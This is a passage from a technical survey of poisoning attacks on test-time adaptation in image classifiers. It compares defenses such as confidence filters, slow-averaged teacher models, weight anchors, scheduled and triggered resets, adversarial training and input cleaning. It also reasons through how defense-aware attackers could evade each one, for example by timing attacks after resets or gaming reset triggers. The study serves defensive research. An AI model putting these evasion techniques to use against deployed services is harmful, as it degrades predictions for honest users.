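The filter also makes the attacker's task harder. Against EATA on CIFAR10-C, NHE without the constraint on the features raised the error rate only to 21.93%, and BLE without it only to 20.16%. To do serious damage, the attacker needed images that the model got confidently wrong, that were spread over the classes, and that had features similar to those of ordinary images. But software can meet these requirements automatically, using a copy of the source model and the service's answers.

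A filter also limits how hard each image can push. The gradient of the entropy with respect to the score of the top class is

−p · (ln(p) + H)

where p is that class's probability. With ten classes and the remaining probability spread evenly, its size is about 0.07 when p is 99% and 0.56 when p is 81%. So an image that passes a strict threshold changes the model less, and the attacker needs more of them. In RTTDP, the attacker had half of the stream.

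The same formula suggests a stronger attack than BLE. BLE rewards confidence without limit, but an attacker who knows EATA's threshold could aim for wrong predictions that only just pass it. Even after EATA's weights, which favor confident predictions, the gradient at 81% confidence is between three and four times as large as at 99%. The attacker could find such images by optimizing through a smooth version of the filter. BLE's results are therefore better read as a minimum for what a defense-aware attacker can do to EATA.

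### Filters that use other signals

Later methods keep the entropy threshold and add to it. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) extends SAR by regularizing the model's features to keep them from collapsing. *POEM* (2025) finds that groups of images in the same entropy range differ in how accurate their pseudo-labels are, so entropy alone can't identify the reliable pseudo-labels.

DeYO looks at the shape of the object. As *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) describes the filter, the service makes a second copy of each image by cutting it into patches and shuffling them. An image passes if its entropy is low enough and if

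p(x) − p(x′)

exceeds a second threshold, where p(x) is the probability of the predicted class for the original image and p(x′) is its probability for the shuffled copy. Shuffling destroys the object's shape but keeps its colors and textures. If the model is still just as sure of its answer, it was probably not recognizing the object.

*Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) argues that filtering can still admit unreliable images. In its example from PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the model adapted to 28% of the test images but only 15% had correct predictions. The paper's own filter combines two criteria based on transformed copies of each image, and also recovers many images that a strict entropy threshold would discard.

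These filters are designed to catch confident mistakes on naturally shifted images, not malicious ones. DeYO's second test might even make malicious images look more reliable. Malicious changes to an image often depend on the exact position of each pixel, so shuffling the patches would probably destroy their effect. The probability of the wrong class would then fall sharply, which DeYO treats as a sign of reliability. If it didn't fall far enough, the attacker could add the shuffled copy to the loss and search for images that pass both tests. Random patch orders would make that search require more computation, because the attacker would have to average over many of them.

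## Weight averaging, consistency checks and anchoring

Some TTA methods learn from most incoming images, rather than filtering them, but make it harder for any one image to change the model's answers. Some average the weights over many updates, some compare predictions on altered copies of an image, and some hold the weights near their source values. Researchers designed these techniques to keep adaptation stable over long streams of benign images. But CoTTA and ROID, the two methods that best withstood Su and colleagues' 2024 poisoning attacks on CIFAR10-C, both use such techniques.

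### A teacher that follows slowly

Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, designed CoTTA for conditions that keep changing, as when a car drives out of fog into rain. The service keeps two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, which both start as the source model. For each batch:

1. The teacher predicts labels, and the service returns them to the users.
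2. The student takes a gradient step that brings its class probabilities closer to the teacher's.
3. The service moves the teacher's weights slightly toward the student's.

The student's loss in step 2 is

−Σ y · log q

where y is the teacher's probability for a class and q is the student's. Step 3 is an EMA of the weights:

teacher ← α · teacher + (1 − α) · student

CoTTA adapts every weight in the network, whereas TENT changes only γ and β. After each batch, CoTTA also resets a few random student weights to their source values (see the next section).

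The student learns only where its predictions differ from the teacher's. The gradient of its loss with respect to its score for a class is q − y, the student's probability for that class minus the teacher's. So if both models confidently assign a malicious image to the same wrong class, the student learns almost nothing from it, whereas TENT's loss would reinforce the mistake.

### Agreement between altered copies

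If the source model's confidence in its prediction for an image is below a threshold, CoTTA sets y to the average of the teacher's predictions for 32 copies of the image with random changes in color, position, sharpness and noise. Otherwise, y is the teacher's prediction for the original image. Wang, Fink and colleagues added this condition because altering images the source model was confident about sometimes reduced accuracy.

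Altered copies help against malicious images because a carefully computed pattern of pixels often stops working when the image shifts or blurs. Suppose a malicious photograph of a dog makes the student assign "cat" a probability of 98%, but the teacher's average over the altered copies is only 30%. The gradient for the "cat" score is then 0.98 − 0.30 = 0.68, so the update lowers the student's score for "cat" and reduces the error the attacker meant to reinforce.

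Both techniques also improved accuracy when there was no attacker. Wang, Fink and colleagues tested on CIFAR10-C's 15 corruption types in sequence, where TENT had an error rate of 20.7%. Using a student with an averaged teacher reduced the error to 18.3%, adding altered copies reduced it to 17.4%, and adding random restoration reduced it to 16.2%.

Later work casts some doubt on whether the copies help. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tested CoTTA with 1 copy and with 32, repeating the test sequence many times. The results were nearly the same, and on DomainNet-126, another image collection, using one copy was 2% to 4% more accurate. With either number of copies, CoTTA lost accuracy over time on ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renderings, so an attacker may be attacking a model that is already slowly getting worse.

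### Averaging delays a sustained attack

With α at 0.999, as in Su and colleagues' tests, a malicious step that shifts the student for one batch enters the teacher with a weight of 0.001. If the attacker keeps the student at the shifted value for n steps, the teacher has covered

1 − 0.999ⁿ

of the distance.

| Steps with the student shifted | Share of the shift that reaches the teacher |
|---|---|
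| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

Averaging therefore delays a sustained attack but does not limit its eventual effect, and it delays recovery just as much. Even if the student returns to its old weights as soon as the attack stops, the teacher needs 693 steps to lose half of the damage. In practice the student may recover more slowly, because it is learning from a damaged teacher.

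A full pass through CIFAR10-C's corruption types, with 150,000 images in 750 batches of 200, is still a short test by this measure. If an attacker shifted the student in the first batch and held it there, the teacher would have moved 53% of the way to the student by the end, and about 30% on average over the pass. An error rate averaged over the stream would therefore mostly reflect the period before the damage reached the teacher.

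### Holding the weights near the source

An anchor pulls the weights back to fixed values, so it can limit an attack that goes on indefinitely. EATA's anchor is a penalty that Niu and colleagues added so that the model would not forget how to classify ordinary, uncorrupted images. It adds to the filtered entropy loss

c · Σ ω · (θ − θ₀)²

where θ is an adapted weight, θ₀ is its source value, c sets the strength of the penalty, and the sum runs over all the adapted weights. The importance ω comes from Fisher information, which is the average squared gradient of the model's loss with respect to that weight. A large ω means that small changes in the weight have a large effect on predictions for ordinary images. The calculation normally takes labels, but EATA uses pseudo-labels on a small set of such images. As *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024) explains,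 the service needs to compute ω only once, before adaptation begins. A malicious input can't change it later.

Suppose that malicious images pull on one weight with a constant gradient of size g. The weight stops moving where the penalty pulls back equally hard, at a distance from its source value of

g / (2cω)

A weight with a tenth of the importance can therefore move ten times as far. Some weights that hardly matter for clear photographs may matter for snowy ones, and an attacker could concentrate on those. Raising c would tighten the limit, but it would also hold back useful adaptation.

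ROID, which Marsden, Döbler and Yang published in 2024, anchors its weights by averaging them with the source model's. In the notation of *R.I.P*, the service sets the weights after each update to

α · source + (1 − α) · updated

and the next update starts from there. Here α multiplies the source weights, so a small value means a weak anchor. If α is 0.01 and every malicious update pushes a weight by the same amount s, the weight can never move further than 99s from its source value. When the pushing stops, the displacement halves about every 69 steps. The limit grows with s, though, and it is no guarantee of safety, because a shift well within it may be enough to change many predictions.

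### Results under poisoning

After the entropy threshold, Su and colleagues added altered copies and then weight averaging to their ablation. On CIFAR10-C, with half of the stream poisoned, these two additions gave the following error rates.

| Version | Error rate under BLE | Error rate under NHE |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy minimization with threshold | 46.24% | 35.86% |
| The same, with agreement between altered copies | 24.01% | 20.05% |
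| The same, with an EMA teacher | 20.22% | 19.76% |

Using altered copies of images reduced error by 22 points under BLE, the attack that the filter had handled badly. Su and colleagues suggest that altering a malicious image shifts it in a less harmful direction. The EMA teacher reduced error by another 4 points under BLE and by almost nothing under NHE, but little error remained by then, so the ablation can't show how much averaging protects by itself.

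TeBN is a useful comparison because RTTDP's separate poisoned batches can't affect it. Wang, Fink and colleagues measured its error rate on CIFAR10-C at 20.4%, using the same type of network and severity of corruption. The fully defended version did hardly any better, so the combined defenses may have worked partly by preventing the model from learning much. The comparison is rough, since the two papers' results for plain TENT differ by a point. The error of each version without an attack would help to show whether the defenses limited learning, but the ablation doesn't report it.

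CoTTA and ROID kept more of their benefit. The next table gives their error rates when the poisoned batches were spread evenly through the stream. The last column shows Wang, Fink and colleagues' results for recomputing statistics alone.

| Benchmark and method | No attack | BLE | NHE | Most damaging attack tested | Statistics alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-C, CoTTA | 16.46% | 18.12% | 17.54% | 18.34% | 20.4% |
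| CIFAR10-C, ROID | 16.37% | 19.06% | 17.00% | 19.12% | 20.4% |
| CIFAR100-C, CoTTA | 32.13% | 32.81% | 32.50% | 32.81% | 35.4% |
| CIFAR100-C, ROID | 29.11% | 32.27% | 31.48% | 32.27% | 35.4% |
| ImageNet-C, CoTTA | 63.02% | 66.40% | 63.84% | 68.83% | 72.1% |
| ImageNet-C, ROID | 53.42% | 57.10% | 57.72% | 59.89% | 72.1% |

On CIFAR10-C, the BLE attack raised CoTTA's error rate by less than 2 points and ROID's by less than 3, the smallest increases of any methods in the study. EATA's rose by 27. These results don't show which technique limited the damage, because both methods combine several. CoTTA uses weight averaging, altered copies of the inputs and restoration of source weights, while ROID averages its weights with the source model's and gives more weight to certain and diverse predictions.

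The results on ImageNet-C are less reassuring. The most damaging attack maximized the loss on the correct label, using the source model and ignoring every later update. When the poisoned batches came in bursts, it raised CoTTA's error rate from 62.51% to 72.39%, about the same as the error rate from recomputing the statistics alone. ROID's error rate rose by almost as much, from 50.36% to 59.76%, but stayed well below 72%.

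The burst was likely worse for CoTTA because the student moved further, with fewer benign batches in between to pull it back. Averaging alone doesn't explain the difference, since a hundred shifted steps move the teacher about as far whether they arrive together or are spread out.

CoTTA's confidence threshold may also have helped the attacker, who designs the images using the source model. CoTTA uses the same model to decide whether to make altered copies of an image, so it wouldn't check images that the source model labels wrongly with high confidence. The experiments don't test this explanation, and CoTTA's resistance to the same attack on the CIFAR benchmarks counts somewhat against it.

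### Attacks that these tests left out

The results for CoTTA and ROID show one of the warning signs that a search for damaging inputs has failed. On ImageNet-C, the plain attack beat BLE and NHE against both methods, even though those two had better information about the current model. On CIFAR10-C, the most damaging attack on both methods was another simple one, which designs images on the source model to be classified as the next class in the list. Su and colleagues' attacks therefore don't show the worst that an attacker could do to CoTTA or ROID.

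None of these attacks took the defenses into account when searching for malicious inputs. An attacker who knew about the altered copies could average the gradient over many random alterations, as Athalye and colleagues did against randomized defenses, and look for images that the model still misclassifies under most of them. With 32 copies, each step of the search would take about 32 times as much computation. The confidence threshold would be easier to get past, because the source model never changes and a grey-box attacker has a copy of it. To exploit the slow average, the attacker would push the student in one direction for many hundreds of steps and measure the damage at the end of the stream instead of averaging it over the whole stream.

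*R.I.P* comes closest to such a test, because it exploits altered copies without having to design images that survive them. The attacker needs only labeled images and the service's answers:

1. Choose one class as the victim and submit images of it.
2. Keep every image that the model mislabels.
3. Submit those images again in the next batch, add any new mistakes, and repeat.

The attacker submits unmodified images that the model already misclassifies. The model will often still misclassify such an image after its color or position changes, so training on altered copies reinforces the mistake and spreads it to nearby images. With each round, the boundary between the classes moves further into the victim class's region. In a two-class simulation, the model stopped predicting the victim class only when the attacker reused mistakes and the model also trained on altered copies. Without the copies,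 the boundary moved but the model still predicted the victim class for some images.

*R.I.P* ran the attack for 500 batches of 64 images, all with the same type of noise, and repeated it with ten victim classes. The table shows error rates averaged over these classes, without and with the attack.

| Method | CIFAR10-C | CIFAR100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 72.92% | 39.37% | 81.55% |
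| CoTTA | 31.05%, 34.17% | 42.62%, 43.83% | 75.24%, 75.93% |
| ROID | 28.36%, 37.19% | 28.85%, 47.29% | 70.61%, 75.36% |
| EATA | 29.52%, 34.88% | 29.26%, 42.51% | 75.68%, 75.71% |

The attack in *R.I.P* raised ROID's error rate on CIFAR100-C by 18 points, to well above the unadapted model's. Su and colleagues' attacks had raised it by at most 5 points on the same benchmark. The *R.I.P* attacker had far less information but was active in the stream for much longer, so the two sets of results differ in more than the design of the attack. Still, ROID's resistance to poisoned pixels clearly didn't carry over to the *R.I.P* attack.

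CoTTA held up much better. *R.I.P* attributes this to its use of pseudo-labels from the teacher, which was also the safer choice in the researchers' comparison using a simpler model. But slow averaging may have delayed some of the damage, since at an α of 0.999, 500 steps move a teacher only 39% of the way to a shifted student.

In the same simpler model, stronger alterations made the attack more harmful. Slower weight averaging and averaging with the source weights both reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. *R.I.P* also claims that the attack succeeds only against methods that use random alterations. This claim is too broad, because EATA's error rate on CIFAR100-C still rose by 13 points, even though the paper describes EATA as a method that doesn't train on altered copies.

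Altered copies of an image can be a strong defense against attacks that depend on exact pixel values, but they can be a weakness against attacks that use images the model would misclassify anyway, because they reinforce those mistakes. An operator who relies on them would also need a way to notice a user who keeps submitting the same misclassified images.

### Anchored weights and open statistics

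All of these defenses act on what the model learns, so none of them stops an attack through the batch statistics. In the earlier example with five activations, one malicious value changed the sign of another image's activation without changing γ or β, so an anchor would have had nothing to correct.

Park and colleagues measured this gap in their cumulative attacks on CIFAR10-C, in which DIA's images made up 20% of every batch.

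| Method | Attack success rate, targeted | Error rate under the indiscriminate attack |
|---|---|---|
| TeBN, which never changes the weights | 84.04% | 35.30% |
| TENT | 74.18% | 35.70% |
| EATA, with its filters and penalty | 75.73% | 35.30% |

EATA did about as badly as TENT. The attack success rates are better evidence than the published average error rates, which contain discrepancies. TeBN is equivalent to using the strongest possible anchor, because its weights always equal the source weights, yet the attack succeeded more often against it than against EATA or TENT. Replacing the mean with the median made far more difference, cutting the success rate against EATA to 21.02%.

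DIA's simplified form targets only the statistics, so these tests don't measure how well the penalty protects the weights. RTTDP's tests don't measure how well CoTTA and ROID protect the statistics, and Park and colleagues didn't test either method.

CoTTA gives the user the teacher's prediction for the original image, and the altered copies affect only what the student learns from that image. If the teacher normalizes with batch statistics, a malicious image in the same batch could change that prediction even if the attacker has not changed the teacher's weights.

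## Resetting weights

A slow average delays the damage that malicious inputs do to the weights, and an anchor limits it. A reset removes the damage by returning weights to their source values, but it also removes what the model has learned from benign inputs. Researchers have proposed several rules for when to reset and how much. These rules were designed for models that collapse without an attacker, so most of the evidence concerns that kind of collapse.

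### Starting again every 1,000 batches

*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested the simplest rule, which is to return all the adapted weights to their source values after every 1,000 batches of 64 images. Between resets, it adapts the model with ETA, which is EATA without its anchor.

They also built a benchmark, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), to test adaptation over long periods. Each run has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the usual sequence of ImageNet-C corruptions. Every image has two corruptions, and from one image to the next, one slowly fades while the other grows. They set the three difficulty levels so that an unadapted ResNet-50 is about 34%, 17% or 2% accurate. They call a model collapsed if its accuracy falls below that of the unadapted model. The table shows accuracy.

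| Method | ImageNet-C sequence | CCC, easy | CCC, medium | CCC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| TeBN | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| TENT | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| RDumb (ETA with resets) | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

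The effect of the resets is clearest in the last two rows, where they raised ETA's accuracy on the medium level from 1.1% to 38.9%. EATA's anchor also prevented collapse on this network, but not on a vision transformer. There, EATA reached 38.5% on the medium level, compared with 42.0% for the unadapted model and 50.2% for RDumb.

CoTTA collapsed on all three levels of CCC, although it had withstood Su and colleagues' poisoning attacks better than almost any other method. Those attacks ran on much shorter streams, so CoTTA's resistance to them is little evidence that it can run safely for months. Whether a method collapses also depends on the dataset. Press and colleagues found that even TENT didn't collapse on CIFAR10-C after 100 million images.

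### Restoring a few weights at a time

CoTTA spreads its resets out. After each batch, every weight in the student has a small chance p of returning to its source value. The share of weights that the service has not yet restored after n steps is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.01, the share of weights not yet restored falls to half after 69 steps and to 5% after about 300. Press and colleagues report that CoTTA restores 0.1% of the weights per step, so restoring half of them takes 693 steps.

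A restored weight can move away again while the attack continues. If malicious inputs push a weight by the same amount s at every step and p is 0.01, its average distance from the source value settles at 99s. An anchor that mixes in 1% of the source weights at each step would limit every weight to that distance, but restoration limits only the average. At any moment, about one weight in twenty has gone at least 300 steps without being restored and is at least 300s from its source value.

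Wang, Fink and colleagues restore only the student's weights. Users receive the teacher's predictions, and the teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's, so a restored weight can take hundreds of further steps to affect those predictions.

### Resetting on signs of trouble

SAR resets only when the model seems to have collapsed. A collapsed model makes near-certain predictions for every image, so Niu and colleagues keep a moving average of the entropy loss and reset the adapted weights to their original values when it drops below a small threshold. They added this rule for the few cases in which SAR's filter and sharpness-aware updates fail.

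Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, try to act earlier, by measuring how far the predictions concentrate on a few classes. Their method, Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR), averages the class scores over the batch, turns them into probabilities p with the softmax function, and computes

C = Σ p · log(p)

C is entropy with the sign reversed. With ten classes, it is −2.30 if the probabilities are equal and 0 if one class has all the probability. The service resets when C exceeds its running average. The larger the excess, the more layers it resets, starting from the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin. ASR then pulls the most important weights back toward values it accumulated before the reset, so the model keeps some of what it learned.

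On the hardest level of CCC, ASR raised ETA's accuracy to 17.10%, compared with 9.77% for resets every 1,000 batches. ROID's accuracy was 22.21% with ASR and 15.41% with the regular resets. ROID's processing time per batch rose from 0.125 to 0.2 seconds.

Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, compares the current entropy H with its recent mean m and standard deviation d, and resets when

|H − m| / d > k

with the best results at k = 2.5. On the medium level of CCC, in streams of a million images, this raised accuracy from 41.61% with fixed resets to 44.20%. A version that measures how far the predicted probabilities have moved from earlier ones reached 43.75%. Mishra also tried partial resets, which average the current weights with the source weights, but they did hardly better than fixed resets. After an attack, a partial reset with equal weights would leave half of the damage in place.

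### How long the damage lasts

Suppose an attacker needs 50 malicious batches to damage the weights, and the service resets them every 1,000 batches. If the attacker starts right after a reset, the damage can last for the remaining 950 batches, or 60,800 images at RDumb's batch size. If the attack ends just before a reset, it affects nobody afterwards. An attacker who chooses the time at random can expect about 475 batches of damage, so knowing the schedule doubles the harm.

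Keeping the reset schedule secret may not help much, because a grey-box attacker has a copy of the source model and can compare its answers with the service's. If the two suddenly agree much more closely, the service has probably just reset.

A random schedule would remove the advantage of timing an attack. For example, the service could reset after each batch with a probability of 1 in 1,000, so that the time since the last reset wouldn't help an attacker predict the next one. But an attack would then cause almost 1,000 batches of damage on average, regardless of when it came, which is slightly worse for users than a fixed schedule that the attacker knows. To bring the average down to 475, the service would have to reset about twice as often.

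Shorter intervals reduce accuracy surprisingly little. Press and colleagues measured accuracy for several intervals on a sequence of four corruptions set aside for tuning. The last two columns are for the example attacker, who needs 50 batches and starts right after each reset.

| Batches between resets | Accuracy without an attack | Damaged batches after each attack | Share of the stream the attacker must supply |
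|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 42.1% | 75 | 40% |
| 250 | 44.4% | 200 | 20% |
| 500 | 46.0% | 450 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 46.7% | 950 | 5% |
| 2,000 | 46.4% | 1,950 | 2.5% |

Halving the interval to 500 batches lowered accuracy by 0.7 points and doubled the number of malicious inputs needed to keep the model damaged. An interval of 125 resets the model before it has finished adapting, since ETA took about 200 batches to reach its best accuracy. The benefit of a short interval also depends on how quickly the attacker can damage the model. An attacker who needs only 5 batches could keep it damaged at an interval of 125 with 4% of the stream.

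The extreme case is to reset the weights before every input, as one version of TTT does. Cong and colleagues attacked the other version because it is much more accurate.

### Repair by benign inputs

These calculations assume that damage lasts until the next reset, but benign inputs also change the weights and may repair some of it. Cong and colleagues note that benign inputs influence how well poisoning works because the model keeps adjusting to them. Their results fit this, since ten poisoned images in a row did much more damage to a TTT model than poisoning a tenth of a mixed stream. But the first test had no benign inputs between the poisoned ones, and the two tests differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure how fast benign inputs repair damage.

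A model damaged by malicious inputs may not recover on its own if it adapts with an entropy-based method, because it learns from its own wrong predictions. The accuracy of ETA, one such method, declined after its peak even when all the inputs were benign.

### The cost of starting over

A full reset can immediately lower accuracy for users. Lim and colleagues compared accuracy in the ten batches before and the ten after each of RDumb's resets on the hardest level of CCC. About 40% of the resets lowered accuracy, by 11.55 points on average, while the others raised it by an average of 4.32 points. After a harmful reset, the model took an average of 214 batches to regain its earlier best accuracy. With ASR, 38% of resets were harmful, but they lowered accuracy by an average of only 2.50 points, and recovery took 32 batches.

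Lim and colleagues conclude that RDumb spends 20% of its steps recovering. That seems too high, because only harmful resets need recovery. If 40% of resets are harmful, the share is closer to 9%. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* also objects to the sudden drops after resets, and doubts that one reset interval could suit every case. Both criticisms are fair, but ETA without resets had an accuracy of 0.32% on the hardest level of CCC.

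### Attacks on the trigger

A triggered reset depends on the model's predictions, which an attacker can influence. Suppose a service uses Mishra's rule, with a mean entropy of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. It resets the model if entropy falls below 0.25 or rises above 0.75. If an attacker raises the standard deviation to 0.3 by sending inputs with widely varying entropy, the lower limit becomes −0.25. Entropy can't be negative, so the model could collapse into complete certainty without triggering a reset. Mishra acknowledges that these signals may be unreliable under adversarial perturbations.

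SAR's rule has a similar weakness. It detects a model that has become certain about nearly everything, so an attacker can try to make the model wrong without making it that certain. The attacker can also submit images whose predictions are just certain enough to pass SAR's filter, which keeps the average loss above the reset threshold.

ASR is harder to mislead gradually. It resets whenever a batch's C, which measures how concentrated the predictions are, exceeds the running average, so an attacker can't slowly raise that average between resets. But a model can make many mistakes while spreading its predictions evenly over the classes, which keeps C low. BLE assigns its wrong labels evenly, so it might do much of its damage without triggering a reset.

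The step that recovers earlier knowledge is a more serious concern. If an attacker shifts the weights before a reset, the accumulated values include part of that shift, and ASR pulls the model back toward it after the reset. Lim and colleagues saw a comparable effect without an attacker. When they made the rule wait for a larger excess before resetting, damaged weights entered the accumulated values, and ETA's average accuracy over a repeating sequence of corruptions fell from 36.90% to 28.29%. ETA's accuracy without ASR was 35.88%.

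An attacker could also trigger resets on purpose to stop the model from adapting, but this does less harm than preventing resets. If the service reset after every batch, users would still benefit from recomputed statistics, which gave 31.5% accuracy on the ImageNet-C sequence, compared with 46.5% for RDumb and 18.0% for the unadapted model. In one test, Lim and colleagues found that a more sensitive trigger improved accuracy even though it caused more unnecessary resets. To guard against missed resets, an operator could combine a trigger with a maximum interval, so that the model eventually resets even if the attacker keeps the trigger from firing.

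### Results under poisoning

Su and colleagues tested only one of these rules, random restoration, separately in their ablation. They used CIFAR10-C, poisoned half of the stream, and restored each weight with a probability of 0.01 per step. The table gives error rates.

| Version | Error rate under BLE | Error rate under NHE |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy minimization | 54.07% | 73.86% |
| Random restoration alone | 29.68% | 50.68% |
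| Threshold, altered copies and EMA teacher | 20.22% | 19.76% |
| The same, with random restoration | 20.41% | 20.30% |

The published table doesn't mark entropy minimization as part of the second version, but it almost certainly was. Su and colleagues describe each defense as an addition to entropy minimization, and restoring weights would have no effect on a model that never updates them.

On that reading, restoration lowered the error rate by 24 points under BLE and 23 under NHE. Under NHE, the error rate was still higher than the unadapted model's 43.81%. NHE's large gradients can probably push the weights far between restorations. Adding restoration to the other three defenses slightly worsened the results, although there was little error left to remove.

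Su and colleagues also attacked SAR and CoTTA, but those results don't separate the effect of resets from that of the methods' other parts. Their main comparison leaves out RDumb. The attacks in DIA, FCA, TePA, RTTDP and *R.I.P* were not designed around a reset schedule either. None of these experiments measured the advantage of attacking right after a reset, which follows from arithmetic.

### What a reset leaves behind

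Resets, like anchors, do not stop an instant attack through the statistics route. They can also leave lasting damage in place, because some methods store information outside the weights. If the service keeps an EMA of the batch statistics, as SoTTA does, a poisoned average remains unless the service resets that too. CoTTA's teacher and any record of past gradients in the optimizer, the procedure that applies the updates, also need their own reset. Mishra's full reset restores the optimizer as well as the weights.

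Damage to an anchor can survive a reset in the same way. Press and colleagues had no training images for EATA's anchor, so they calculated the importance of each weight from the first 2,000 images in the stream. Malicious images among those 2,000 could distort the anchor for as long as the service uses it, however often the service resets the weights.

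## Hardened source models, input cleaning and monitoring

The defenses described so far change how a service adapts. An operator can also choose a source model that is harder to disturb, clean each image before the model adapts to it, or watch the predictions afterward for signs of an attack.

### Training on adversarial examples

Adversarial training shows a model malicious images before its release. For each training image x with the correct label y, the developer looks for the small change δ that most increases the model's loss L, and then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the changed image. The weights should therefore minimize the average over all training images of

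max L(f(x + δ; θ), y), over all changes δ within the pixel limit

The developer has to repeat the search throughout training because the most damaging change depends on the current weights. The method also needs labeled training data. An operator who has only a finished source model can't harden it this way, but can download a hardened one, as Wu and colleagues did.

Adversarial training normally protects the image that the attacker altered. Wu and colleagues expected it to protect other users as well, because adversarial examples shift the batch statistics during training, so the network should learn to classify images correctly despite such shifts.

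One test of hardened source models used the two best adversarially trained ResNet-50 models in RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust models, with TeBN and the targeted form of DIA on ImageNet-C. With 8 malicious images in a batch of 200, hardening cut the attack success rate by about 80%, to below 20%. But with 32 malicious images, the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time. Mixing in the source model's statistics (mDIA) helped further.

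| Source model | Statistics | Malicious images in a batch of 200 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Current batch only | 20 | 100% |
| Standard | Mixed, with source statistics alone in the last layers | 20 | About 50% |
| Hardened | Current batch only | 32 | Over 70% |
| Hardened | Mixed, 60% source | 20 | About 20% |

DIA's attacker has the model's weights, so it searched for malicious images using the hardened network itself, which has no separate defensive component to get around. These results are therefore better evidence than a test with images designed for another model. But they cover only attacks through the batch normalization statistics, because TeBN never updates the weights.

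Wu and colleagues conclude that hardening preserves accuracy, based on results for corrupted images, where recomputing the statistics greatly improved the hardened models. These results don't establish how much accuracy hardening loses on clear photographs, and they cite other work on the trade-off between robustness and usefulness. An operator whose users send mostly clear photographs should measure that loss before switching models.

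Training a model to withstand natural image corruption gives limited protection against DIA. AugMix and DeepAugment train a network on heavily altered, but not malicious, images. With 5 malicious images in the batch, AugMix lowered DIA's success rate against TeBN from 80.80% to 72.53%, and DeepAugment lowered it to 67.20%. With 10, the rates were 98.40% and 96.00%, compared with 99.47% for the standard model.

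### Hardening against poisoned updates

Cong and colleagues tested adversarial training against TePA, an attack that damages the model's weights. They used a ResNet-18 with TTT, which learns by predicting how far an image has been rotated. The network used group normalization, which shares no statistics between images, so the test measures only damage done through the weights. They trained the model to classify images and predict their rotation, using both original images and adversarial versions designed to disrupt the rotation task.

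After this adversarial training, 100 poisoned images no longer lowered the model's accuracy on foggy images. The paper's introduction nevertheless lists adversarial training among four ineffective defenses. The main drawbacks were that the training reduced the model's accuracy and that each epoch (one pass through the training data) took about 13 times as long.

The success is also less conclusive than it looks, because TePA's attacker designs images on a surrogate model and Cong and colleagues describe no change to the attack for the hardened model. An attacker who knew of the defense could harden the surrogate in the same way and look for images that still disturb it. DIA's high success rate with 32 images came from a search on the hardened model itself. Neither paper tests the most demanding case, an attacker who has a hardened model's weights and designs images to corrupt its updates.

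### Cleaning images on arrival

Computed changes to an image are often fragile, so a service might destroy them by processing every image before the model adapts to it. Cong and colleagues tested three ways of doing this, again on the TTT model with foggy images and up to 100 poisoned inputs.

| Transformation | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bit-depth reduction, which stores each color value less precisely | 4 bits or 2 bits instead of 8 | Accuracy still fell as poisoned images arrived |
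| JPEG compression, which discards fine detail | Quality 90, 50 and 10 out of 100 | Accuracy still fell, and was lower at lower quality |
| Random resizing with padding | From 32 pixels wide to between 32 and 40, with black borders | No reduction in the damage |

Reducing the bit depth may have failed because rounding can preserve or even enlarge TePA's changes to an image. TePA could change a color value by up to 32 of 255 levels. With 4 bits, the remaining levels are 17 apart, so a change of 32 survives the rounding. With 2 bits, they are 85 apart. If color values are evenly spread, rounding then removes a change of 32 in about five out of eight cases but increases it to 85 in the other three.

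The service can't identify which images are malicious, so it has to clean all of them, which also removes detail from honest users' images. Cong and colleagues accounted for this by cleaning the images they used to measure accuracy.

The attacker did not design the attack to withstand any of these transformations. However, to make poisoned images work on unfamiliar networks, TePA randomly resizes them during the search, with a probability of one half at each step. Images that still work after this resizing are likely to work against a service that resizes its inputs as a defense.

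If malicious images designed without regard to JPEG compression get through the defense, an attacker who optimizes through the compression should do at least as well, so the simpler test is enough to show that the defense fails. A defense-aware test would have been necessary only if cleaning had seemed to work. Croce and colleagues' re-tests of more elaborate cleaning defenses show how misleading such apparent success can be.

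Cleaning also assumes that malicious changes look different from the damage that the model is supposed to handle. Wu and colleagues violated this assumption by adding artificial snow to clear photographs and optimizing the strength and direction of the flakes, rather than altering pixels freely. The malicious images are hard to distinguish from others in a snowy batch, and a service that could reliably remove the snow wouldn't need to adapt to it. With 20 malicious images in the batch, the attack succeeded 64% of the time against TeBN and 68% against TENT. The corresponding attack with fog succeeded 84% and 76% of the time.

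### Watching predictions without labels

A service doesn't have the correct labels for its users' images, so it can't measure a drop in accuracy, but it can track how often the model predicts each class. A batch of 200 images from ten equally common classes should produce 20 predictions per class, give or take about 4. If an attack makes the model label every dog as a cat, cat predictions rise to about 40 and dog predictions fall to zero.

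Even an attacker who wants to change only a few dogs may cause such a spike. Images of the same class have similar features, so a shift in the batch statistics that moves some of them across a class boundary tends to take others along. Nguyen and Nguyen measured the effect on CIFAR-10-C with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ p · log(p/q)

where p is the share of predictions that a class receives under attack and q is its share without one. For FCA, adapted to target a chosen label, the divergence was above 0.03. With ten equally common classes, this corresponds to one class rising from 10% of predictions to about 18% while the others shrink evenly.

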